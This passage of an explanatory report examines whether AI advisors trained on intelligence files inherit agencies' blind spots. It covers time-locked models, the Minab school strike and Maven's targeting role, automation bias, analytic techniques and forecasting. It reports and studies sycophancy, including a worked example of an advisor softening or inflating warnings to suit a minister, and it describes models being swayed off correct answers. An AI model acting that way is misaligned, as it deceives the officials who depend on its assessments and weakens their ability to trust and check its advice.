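
Low surprise at a phrase does not show that a model foresaw the event it describes. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. One of them had predicted neither the Second World War nor Stalin's secret police, but its surprise at the Polish phrase for "second world war" was only 0.73 bits per byte, because each word was ordinary at the time. Its surprise at "NKWD", the Polish abbreviation for the secret police, was 8.17.

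Surprise also depends on which kinds of documents the model was trained on. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained three small models on classical Chinese: one on text up to 1644, one on text up to 1840, and one on the 1840 collection plus 2.7 per cent more text from later material, mostly court records and books. Liu tested them on official histories and divided each model's surprise by that of a modern model. For the 1840 model, this ratio was 33 per cent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. The added material cut the increase to 16 per cent, and the two models' scores differed only from the 1820s, when the added court records began.

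Accounts of events after 1840 were 17 per cent more surprising to the 1644 model than to the 1840 model, although neither was trained on records of those years. Liu attributes this to the 1840 model's greater familiarity with the official prose of the period. Training a model on an intelligence agency's files would probably also make it less surprised by anything written in the agency's style, whether true or not.

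The size of the numbers is another reason not to interpret them as forecasts. At TypewriterLM's average of 1.24 bits per byte, a 100-letter description of an event before 1913 has a probability of less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. The probability is this low even though the event had already happened, because there are countless other ways to describe it. To get a forecast, a researcher has to ask the model a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

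### Talkie and the next world war

When asked whether a second world war was coming, Talkie answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away" (The Decoder, *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*). This looks like an inherited blind spot, since many people who had lived through the first war hoped there would not be another.

But one answer is weak evidence for that. Talkie's output also included a warning of "smouldering animosities" in Europe and named China and Japan as a possible flashpoint, nine months before Japan invaded Manchuria. Levine and colleagues found that the model could also produce some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, because their filter had missed some later text. They had also used modern Claude models to train it in conversation, which may have affected the hedging in its answers.

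Talkie's answers may not reflect the opinions of 1930. When asked about 2026, it predicted that steamships would link London and New York in ten days, although the liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in less than a week. A cutoff sets only the latest date of the training text, and much of that text can be decades older. A model trained on intelligence files up to 1978 could give an answer that analysts had abandoned in 1965.

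The Polish model made stranger mistakes. When Kocur prompted it for the date when the Berlin Wall fell, it answered 1896 and described the collapse of a building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently taking the union for one between royal houses. These errors show how a model can interpret something new as the nearest familiar thing, without any sign of doubt. The model did not inherit them from Poles of the time, because neither the Berlin Wall nor the European Union existed yet. An advisor trained on old files might misinterpret a new kind of weapon in the same way.

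A broader problem with using these models to study intelligence agencies is that they learned mostly from published text. Almost 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text came from books in Harvard's library, and four-fifths of the Polish text came from one digital library in Kraków. Books contain few agents' reports or intercepted messages. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour, and that a model of texts may not be a model of their writers' minds.

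### An experiment that would test inheritance directly

Time-locked models make a direct test possible. Researchers would train three models, one on an agency's declassified files, one on outside sources such as newspapers and foreign broadcasts, and one on both. All three would have the same design, amount of training text and cutoff date. The researchers would then ask each model about events after the cutoff and compare its errors with those in the agency's estimates from the time.

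Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Liu's Chinese models are the closest in design, since they differ mainly in the documents they were trained on, but they measure surprise rather than judgement. According to Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, researchers in Zurich and Mannheim have presented time-locked models for reconstructing past beliefs and forecasting elections. Those uses are closer to the experiment's purpose.

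The questions would have to include cases where nothing happened, such as military exercises that didn't lead to an attack and unpopular rulers who stayed in power. Otherwise a model that always predicted disaster would get a perfect score. The researchers should choose the questions by a fixed rule, such as asking about every border in a region every three months, so that famous failures don't dominate. They should also ask the model for the probability of "yes" instead of an essay. Underwood and colleagues found that historical models did best when scored on the probabilities they gave to possible answers, but could not compete with commercial models when the historical models had to write their own answers.

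Suppose the questions cover 40 attacks, of which the agency foresaw 20 and missed 20. The models might produce these results:

| Training text | Misses among the 20 attacks the agency missed | Misses among the 20 the agency foresaw | All misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside sources | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Agency files | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Both | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The model trained on both the agency's files and outside sources misses as many attacks in total as the model trained on outside sources alone. But it misses three more of the attacks that the agency missed, and three fewer of those the agency foresaw. This pattern would be expected if the model inherited the agency's errors along with its knowledge. The same comparison for non-events would show whether it also inherited the agency's false alarms.

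### What stands in the way

The agency probably has too little text in its files to train a useful model from scratch. Kocur uses a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight. A million cables of 500 words each would contain roughly 670 million tokens, enough for a model with about 33 million weights, or one four-hundredth of Talkie's size. A better plan would be to train one time-locked model on public text, then continue training three copies on equal amounts of text: one on agency files, one on outside sources and one on a mixture.

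Public text from the right period exists. *NoLBERT* (2025) is a small model trained only on text from 1976 to 1995, and *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model for each year, each on about 100 billion tokens. Yearly models would let researchers ask about many years without using a model trained on the answers. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Malamud, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) trains models with up to 4 billion weights on a trillion tokens of dated text and reports that scale substantially narrows the gap with ordinary models.

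**Wrong dates** could ruin the experiment. Liu's first Chinese collection included the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, because a program mistook his surname for a sixth-century dynasty. TypewriterLM learned that Czechoslovakia was founded in 1918, probably because a library had dated every volume of a mining yearbook to 1882, when the series began. Declassified files can also contain later text, such as a cover note that someone added years afterward. A single memo about "our failure to foresee the Shah's fall" could reveal the answer to a question about 1978.

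**Selective declassification** is harder to fix, because researchers can't train a model on files they don't have. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016) describes gaps in the State Department's cables from the 1970s, the same kind of record that Kern and colleagues searched for warnings. The collection has no Top Secret documents, and for 410,539 withdrawn cables the government has released only the metadata. About 5 per cent of both the withdrawn and the released cables were originally Secret, so withdrawal did not simply follow the level of classification. The metadata can show which embassies and subjects have the most missing cables. But a model might still miss an attack because the government withheld a warning that its analysts had read.

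The comparison would also understate how much the files contributed if newspapers had repeated the agency's errors.

Even a well-run experiment might have too few cases. In the invented results, the model trained on agency files missed five more of the 20 attacks than the one trained on outside sources. If it missed the same 12 attacks as the other model plus five more, the probability of all five differences going the same way by chance would be about 6 per cent (2 × 0.5⁵), just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Adding smaller events, such as border clashes and cabinet resignations, would provide more cases, but an agency may make different mistakes about resignations than about wars.

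## What happens when officials act on AI advice built on an agency's files?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. American intelligence files still listed the building as part of a naval base, and the American military was using an AI system to help choose its targets. Reporters have traced the strike to the outdated entry, but it is much less clear whether AI made any difference.

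### From naval building to primary school

The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard navy base, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, which draws on New York Times reporting, Iranians fenced off the building, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink. The school also had an online presence for years.

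The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, still labelled the building as military. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the DIA's outdated data to set the coordinates for the strike, according to a New York Times account cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran*.

At least one analyst had noticed the change and noted it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

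The New York Times also reported that the military had used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019, at least three years after the conversion, and should have shown the fence and the new entrances. Their age alone would not explain the mistake, so either someone misread them or nobody compared them with the label.

The DIA may have had little reason to look again. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had not been one of the agency's top priorities because the agency concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. This resembles the selective recording described earlier, except that here the agency had an entry but did not update it.

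Just Security points out that under American doctrine, targeting officers are supposed to check all the available intelligence instead of accepting a label from a database. An optional step called target vetting also tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this one.

### Official findings and anonymous accounts

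Most of this account comes from anonymous sources. Michigan Public (2026) reported that in March a US official said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and that the military opened a formal investigation. The Washington Post (2026) interviewed more than a dozen people, all anonymously, and described a probable intelligence error on the target list.

American officials have said much less in public. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late October, although an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile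 had hit the school.

In September, a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had carried out the strike and had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That conclusion fits an error in the target list better than a stray missile. American officials did not reply when the mission asked them for information, and the State Department rejects its report.

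Published death tolls range from 156 to at least 175, the figure Iranian authorities gave in the first days. In April, Minab's prosecutor reduced the official count from 168 to 156, including a fetus. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. The later, lower counts are probably more reliable because investigators checked them name by name.

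### What part did AI play?

Senior American officials have confirmed that AI had a large role in the campaign as a whole. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), they said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sources, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

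Claude, Anthropic's language model, was part of this system, but accounts of its role differ. The Decoder writes that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither statement refers specifically to the school.

The most specific claim about the school comes from people involved in the internal review. They told Bloomberg that the site was among those Maven had recommended for attack on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site.

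*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had earlier cited former officers and others who blamed people instead. Both accounts could be true, because people could have failed to correct the entry and Maven could then have passed it on.

Nobody has publicly established whether Claude processed the entry for the school, or whether Maven's recommendation changed anyone's decision. Officers might well have picked the same building from the same database without any AI, but that is also unknown. In 1999, long before Maven existed, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map.

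Just Security makes a narrower argument. If Maven used the DIA's labels without checking them, it may have "laundered" an error it did not create by making an old label look like the result of fresh analysis. This is plausible, and Bloomberg's sources support part of it, but only the unpublished inquiry could confirm it.

### Why a stale entry is simpler than a learned bias

The label on the school was correct at first but became wrong when the building changed. One person could have corrected it by editing one field in the database, and any program that read the database afterwards would have had the right information.

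A model trained on old assessments might have learned a bias that leads it to label a new exercise "routine" even though every document about that exercise is accurate and up to date. An agency could distinguish this fault from an inaccurate or outdated document by correcting the document and asking again. If the answer changes, the document was the problem, but if it is still "routine", the cause is somewhere else, perhaps in the model's weights.

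Outdated entries can still create a blind spot. A target database lists places that somebody once thought were military, so the usual error from an outdated entry is treating a civilian building as a target. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. An agency that rarely rechecks its list will make this mistake repeatedly and won't notice until something like Minab happens.

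Minab therefore supports only part of the claim that AI advisors inherit blind spots. The record was wrong and people acted on it, but there is no evidence that a model had learned a mistaken way of judging buildings, the kind of learned error that the experiments in earlier sections examined.

### Telling leaders what they want to hear

Some errors, unlike the old label on the school, depend on who is asking. Politicisation, which may have contributed to the Iraq estimate of 2002, skews assessments towards what leaders want. The closest equivalent in a language model is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user or shift towards the answer the user seems to want.

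An analyst may soften a warning because she wants a promotion or because her earlier warnings annoyed the minister. A model has no career to protect, but its training can have a similar effect. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their own views. All five AI assistants they tested were sycophantic in several kinds of task and sometimes abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it.

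Those assistants are now several generations old, and developers have worked on the problem since, but it has not been easy to remove. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering.

The border case can show how this affects a warning. As before, 30 of 1,000 exercises hide an attack. Suppose an advisor, when asked a neutral question, gives a warning for 80 per cent of the attacks and 20 per cent of the routine exercises. If a minister clearly wants calm, it drops half of its warnings at random. If the minister clearly wants evidence of a threat, it adds a warning in half of the cases where it would have given none.

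| What the minister wants | Attacks with a warning | Routine exercises with a warning | Chance of attack after a warning | Chance of attack with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 24 of 30 | 194 of 970 | 11% | 0.8% |
| Calm | 12 of 30 | 97 of 970 | 11% | 2.0% |
| A threat | 27 of 30 | 582 of 970 | 4.4% | 0.8% |

The minister who wants calm can trust each warning as much as before, but the advisor now misses 18 attacks instead of six. Its reassurance is therefore less reliable, and he cannot tell this from the answers he gets. The minister who wants a threat gets a warning for almost every attack, but also for most of the routine exercises, so a warning means less than half as much as it did.

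Sycophancy could also hide disagreement within a government. A politicised estimate is at least a single document that everyone can read and criticise. But if a hopeful minister and a worried general put the same question to a sycophantic model in their own words, each may get an answer that supports what they already thought. Both could then go into a meeting believing that the AI's answer backs their view.

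Politicisation tends to leave more evidence than a model's shift towards its user's views. Dissenting officials put their objections to the Iraq estimate in writing, and a former senior analyst spoke out later. A model leaves no such dissent or testimony. But an agency that logs the questions can ask the same one again in neutral words and compare the answers, which it can't do with a past meeting between an analyst and a minister.

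The two problems can also combine. If an agency's analysts slanted their assessments for years, a model trained on those assessments may repeat the slant even for a user who has no preference. Rewording the question would not reveal the slant, because it is in the files.

### Do people catch the mistakes?

David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. Whether having a person decide helps depends on how people treat a machine's advice.

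*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They gave a first answer, saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most.

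This is a worrying result for an agency that has just given its whole staff a new tool and a short course in how to use it. But the participants were members of the public judging aircraft in a survey. An intelligence officer has more training and much more at stake, which could make her more careful, though working to a deadline could have the opposite effect.

Professional experience does help doctors resist wrong AI advice, though not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 breast X-rays into standard diagnostic categories. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

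| Radiologists | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that checked only those cases might conclude that experience hardly matters. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists were then right less than half the time, although the X-ray gave them everything they needed to reject the suggestion.

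A reviewer at Central Command may not have been able to catch the error. Military lawyers take part in American targeting to confirm that each target is lawful, but as Just Security observes, a legal review that relied on the DIA's outdated label would not have revealed the mistake. Even a sceptical lawyer could not have found it by rereading the same entry.

Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten that are no longer military, and three reviewers check it, each catching 70 per cent of the errors. If they work from separate sources, the chance that all three miss a given error is 2.7 per cent (0.3³), so on average about 0.3 of the ten will get through. If all three consult the same outdated database, all ten will get through. A fourth reviewer would not help unless he checked something else, such as a recent photograph or a public map. The same applies to a second AI model, since models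 tend to make correlated errors even when different companies make them.

Speed is the other common explanation. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Bloomberg's sources, and former officials told O'Connor that the people behind such systems may be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". But checking fixed buildings need not take long. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 people, which is not much work for a military that had weeks to prepare for the war. If nobody did this check at Minab, the software's speed is probably not the whole reason. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg linked the absence of the civilian-harm specialists to staff cuts and to decisions about their team's purpose.

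People can also ignore good advice. The Israeli officers who dismissed V.'s warnings in 2023 had a theory that ruled out a large attack, and they might have dismissed the same warning from a model.

### When the advice goes back into the files

An agency that uses AI to write assessments, as the CIA has begun to do, will usually keep them in its records, where the next model may learn from them or retrieve them as evidence.

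Even a well-trained model can distort the record this way. In the earlier example, analysts had called 90 of 100 identical-looking exercises routine, and an ideal model learned to give that label a probability of 90 per cent. But each report must give a single verdict, so the model writes the more likely one, "routine", for all of the next 100 exercises. The archive now contains 190 "routine" verdicts out of 200, or 95 per cent. A new model trained on this archive writes "routine" for the next 200 exercises, which raises the share to 97.5 per cent even though the neighbour's behaviour has not changed.

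The agency would prevent this drift if it recorded the probability in each report instead of a single verdict, or if it trained its models on what happened afterwards. Analysts would slow the drift by correcting the drafts, but they can do so only if they have information the model lacks.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found something similar with general text in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a series of language models, each on text that the one before it had produced. Rare cases disappeared first, and these are the cases that matter most to an agency that worries about surprise attacks. The later models eventually produced nonsense.

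That experiment mostly replaced the original text with each new generation, whereas an archive keeps its old text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, added the new text to the original human text, and the models did not collapse. An agency that keeps its old reports is therefore unlikely to end up with a model that writes nonsense. The border example shows a milder problem that can occur even when the agency keeps everything, because each new verdict still changes the proportions of verdicts in the files.

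Retrieval can do the same without any training. Suppose a minister asks about a neighbouring country in a way that reveals the answer they hope for, a sycophantic model gives that answer, and a busy analyst files it after correcting only the grammar. A month later, a colleague asks about the same country. The search finds the filed report, and the model cites it as the agency's view. The minister's hope is now being used as evidence, and nothing in the report shows that it came from the minister's question. Curveball's story similarly reappeared in report after report, but a model can produce the extra reports in an afternoon.

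Acting on the advice can also add to the agency's files. If the only entry after a strike is "target destroyed", a strike on the wrong building looks like a success in the files, and a model trained on them would count it as one. At Minab, journalists, grieving families and UN investigators made public what the building was. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse in a remote district would probably attract no such attention.

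### What software could do better

AI would arguably have prevented the strike on the school if the military had used it differently. The analyst's note had existed since 2019, and the school was visible in satellite images and on public maps. Software can compare thousands of old entries with every note, photograph and map each night, which a person has neither the time nor the patience to do.

Some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with a service such as Google Maps, which could flag doubtful targets for a person to examine, according to The Decoder. Suppose such a program catches eight of the ten wrong entries on the list of 1,000 and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the other 990. People would then have about 58 targets to examine, which would take less than 20 hours at 20 minutes each. Only about one flag in seven would be a real error, but finding eight wrongly listed buildings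 seems well worth the work.

Central Command has tightened its procedures since the Minab strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Outsiders can't yet judge whether the new checks work. They would not catch an error like the one at Minab if the AI compared the target database only with itself.

A model can read only the files it has, and those files might not have included the 2019 note or, in 1973, Siman-Tov's reports. An agency would first have to decide to give the model access to such material, and people who keep information separate often have a good reason, such as protecting a source.

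Software also has no career to protect. In October 1973, a model could have repeatedly warned the head of Israeli military intelligence that his theory was out of date, and nobody could have blamed the warnings on an overdramatic personality. An agency could have a model argue both sides of every question, a job that is unpopular with people because it can strain their friendships with colleagues.

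But the people who choose the software, write its instructions and decide whether to renew the contract have careers to protect. A company that sells an AI advisor to a government wants satisfied customers, and officials may prefer a product that seldom contradicts them. If two models are equally accurate, the one that tells the minister he is wrong less often may win the contract.

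## Which remedies work for analysts, and which would work for models?

In 2004, after the failures over September 11 and Iraq, the US Congress required intelligence agencies to use "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step methods meant to stop analysts from settling on an answer too early. Britain and other Western countries made similar changes. The agencies adopted most of these techniques because they seemed sensible, and researchers have tested only a few. Each technique has a possible counterpart for an AI advisor, and researchers began testing some of these counterparts in 2025 and 2026.

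### Competing hypotheses

Heuer developed the best-known technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how well each piece fits each explanation. She deletes evidence that fits all the explanations equally well. Then she counts only the evidence against each explanation and prefers the one with the least. Finally, she checks whether her conclusion depends on a few doubtful items, and lists future events that would confirm or disprove it.

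In the border case, an analyst would delete the row for troops near the border, since they fit an exercise as well as an attack, but keep the row for unusual orders of blood plasma, which fit an attack better. Sorting the evidence this way is useful, but the scoring rule can go wrong. Suppose four reports strongly support an attack and one strongly contradicts it, for a score of −2. Nothing supports an exercise, and one report mildly contradicts it, for a score of −1. ACH would favour the exercise because it ignores the four supporting reports. It also has no step for base rates, such as only two in a hundred exercises hiding an attack.

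Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and were told to use it. All 50 had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using each tribe's share of the population and 12 clues, such as his language. The correct calculation makes one tribe the most likely, at 46 per cent.

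| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each clue separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on a few items | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Counted only contrary evidence, as ACH requires | 20% | 0% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |

The training changed how the analysts worked, in some ways for the better, but they did no better at picking the right tribe. A random guess would have been right a quarter of the time. Most of the analysts also ignored ACH's central rule, and only one of the 25 rated the clues consistently.

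Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100 per cent, but the totals averaged 177 per cent with ACH and 154 per cent without it. Simple arithmetic helped more than ACH did. Adjusting each analyst's numbers to add up to 100 per cent cut the average error by 35 per cent, and also averaging the numbers across all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent. However, averaging would not have removed a mistaken belief that all the analysts shared.

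The trial was small. Because it gave the analysts a complete list of possible answers, it could not show whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed, such as a limited Egyptian war in 1973. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why ACH should do better on real problems, where evidence is incomplete and sometimes deceptive, but they did not test this.

A language model can fill in an ACH table in seconds, and software can apply the same scoring rule to every row. *GroundWork* (2026) presents a tool in which an analyst writes two competing judgements and compares both with a collection of documents. The evaluation used example cases and experts' opinions, which can show whether analysts would find the tool useful but not whether it makes them more accurate.

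Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Before the Action*. They took 988 cases from sources such as research papers, company filings and accident reports, removed the conclusions, and asked 15 language models to propose explanations worth investigating. In one version the models answered directly, and in the other they could choose from 12 techniques adapted from an intelligence handbook, including ACH. Another language model compared the answers in pairs, and its ranking agreed closely with that of human experts.

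The techniques raised the overall ratings of nine models and lowered those of six. The changes ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, to a loss of 58 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest. The best and worst models were about 340 points apart.

The results behind these averages differed clearly by subject. With the techniques, 12 of the 15 models did better on accident investigations, probably the subject closest to intelligence work, but 13 did worse on biomedical research. The accident investigations required several hypotheses and the biomedical tasks required one, so the techniques may help mainly when a model has to set out a range of explanations. Even then, some models worked out several good explanations but left most of them out of the final answer. The ratings also measured how good the explanations looked to a judge, not whether they were true.

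A model must also use the evidence it has. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), AI agents ran experiments to find the cause of a problem. In 91 per cent of sessions they saw a result, usually a simple one, that could distinguish between the rival explanations, but they diagnosed the cause correctly in only 30 per cent of those sessions. Israel's report of 5 October 1973 had the same fault. It listed the warning signs accurately but concluded that war was unlikely.

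One possible remedy is to have a model estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation, and have ordinary software combine those estimates with the base rate. This would use both supporting and contrary evidence, but it would not help if the estimates came from slanted files. For example, a model trained on Israel's files might have rated it as quite normal for Soviet families to fly home during an exercise.

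### Devil's advocates and the Red Cell

After 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely", to argue against accepted assessments. The unit's head wrote papers on 21 and 26 September 2023 challenging the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza, according to a Channel 12 report relayed in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*.

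He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering. He said both papers went to decision-makers throughout the military and political leadership. He also made the argument at two meetings, one with the head of military intelligence.

The officer gave this account in a letter two months after the attack, when he had every reason to present his warnings as clear. Even as he tells it, he predicted a confrontation of some kind and did not mention a mass invasion. His argument was about Hamas's motives, while V., in Unit 8200, had evidence about Hamas's plan and training. Together they would have made a stronger case, but the published accounts do not show that anyone combined them.

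An official dissenter also has a problem that V. did not. If a unit argues against every assessment, leaders learn nothing from its disagreement, just as they would learn nothing from fuel deliveries that came before every exercise. They have to judge the argument itself, and they may not want to. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that political leaders' worldviews and priorities explain whether they challenge, discount or ignore warnings. If that is right, a better paper in September 2023 might have changed very little.

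The CIA's Red Cell has more freedom to choose its subjects. The agency created it just after September 11 to imagine developments that regular analysts might overlook, and its members write short, deliberately provocative papers. In a February 2010 paper published by WikiLeaks, they considered what might happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

In The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026), former officials still recommend the approach. One of them, Robert Ovelmen, became the Red Cell's co-chief right after the attacks. But the CIA doesn't seem to have published any count of how often the cell's ideas came true or changed a decision. Such a count might also be unfair to a unit that exists to widen the discussion.

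Language models should be good at proposing explanations. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, explanations from the three strongest models got higher ratings overall than those taken from the experts' own documents, although only one model beat the experts on accident investigations. An agency could ask for ten explanations of every exercise at almost no cost, but deciding which ones deserve a person's attention would be harder.

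A model can also act as devil's advocate, but the agency has to keep the accepted view from influencing the other models. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a way to do this for software faults in self-driving heavy vehicles. Several models study each fault in separate sessions, and only one sees the theory in the original report. That model must look for evidence for and against the theory, and its answer is then judged on equal terms with the others. An agency could similarly show last year's assessment to only one of its models.

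The most capable model may not be the best one to assess a devil's advocate's arguments. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that those most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often the easiest to push towards a different one. A model that changes its answer in response to a correct argument may also be swayed by a wrong one. An agency could check this by having the advocate argue that an attack was coming in a hundred cases the agency knows were harmless.

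### Keeping score

Scored forecasts have better evidence behind them than ACH or official dissent. In the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a four-year tournament for a US intelligence research agency, volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events and were scored once the outcome was known. They could take a short course on probabilistic reasoning and common biases, and some worked in teams. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project beat the official control group by 60 per cent in its first year and 78 per cent in its second.

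The project's most famous result, that it beat professional analysts with access to classified information by 25 or 30 per cent, is less impressive than it sounds. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* points out that the analysts used an internal prediction market, apparently with little trading, while the project combined its volunteers' forecasts with a better formula. When the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. This is useful to an agency because changing a formula is much easier than replacing staff.

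An agency can score an AI advisor in the same way, as long as the advisor gives probabilities and somebody records what happened. Developers can also train models on outcomes. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on questions from Polymarket narrowed, but did not close, the gap between language models and superforecasters. The best systems have since caught up with superforecasters on ordinary questions.

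Simply telling a model to follow good forecasting practice does much less. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 extra instructions on four models from 2024, using 100 questions. The team included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who had led the Good Judgment Project. The table shows how some of the instructions changed the Brier score, which averaged between 0.21 and 0.23 for the four models (lower is better).

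| Extra instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Reason in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Carry out a "premortem" (imagine the forecast has failed and ask why) | −0.008 |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

Only the two harmful effects at the bottom were statistically significant. The instruction to use Bayesian reasoning, the mathematically correct way to update a probability, mostly made the models' forecasts more extreme. They were 20 percentage points from 50 per cent on average, compared with 13 without the instruction. The simulated debate, the closest counterpart to a devil's advocate, made almost no difference.

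Current models reason at length without being told to, so they might respond differently to such instructions. But Schoenegger and colleagues also tested two early reasoning models and found no instruction that reliably helped.

### Training on the rare cases

Another approach is to change what training rewards. Ordinary training minimises the average penalty, so a rare kind of case hardly counts. Group-robust training instead minimises the penalty for whichever group the model handles worst:

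min over θ of max over g of E_g[loss]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, g for a group of cases, and E_g[loss] for the average penalty within that group. During training, the algorithm keeps giving more weight to the group with the highest penalty. This method improved the bird network's results on waterbirds photographed on land.

Someone has to define the groups first. This was easy for the bird researchers because they had chosen the backgrounds. An Israeli officer in 1973 would have had to define a group called "Egyptian attacks without long-range bombers", but the accepted theory ruled out any such attack.

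Some methods give extra weight to cases that a first model gets wrong, so nobody has to name groups. In the border archive, this would help by emphasizing the four attacks that analysts had labelled correctly, but it would do harm by also emphasizing cases with accidental labelling errors.

Group-robust training can also distort the model's probabilities. Suppose 20 attacks and 980 routine exercises look identical on paper. Ordinary training would lead the model to give each a 2 per cent chance of being an attack. Group-robust training, with "attack" and "routine" as the groups, would raise this to 50 per cent, because any other figure increases the penalty for one of the groups. A minister who took the 50 per cent literally would mobilise for every exercise.

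**Balanced data** has a similar side effect. An agency could retrain a model on equal numbers of attacks and routine exercises, so that it can no longer do well by always answering "routine". If fuel deliveries come before 80 per cent of attacks and 20 per cent of routine exercises, the retrained model will put the chance of an attack after a delivery at 80 per cent. If only 2 per cent of exercises hide an attack, the true figure is about 7.5 per cent.

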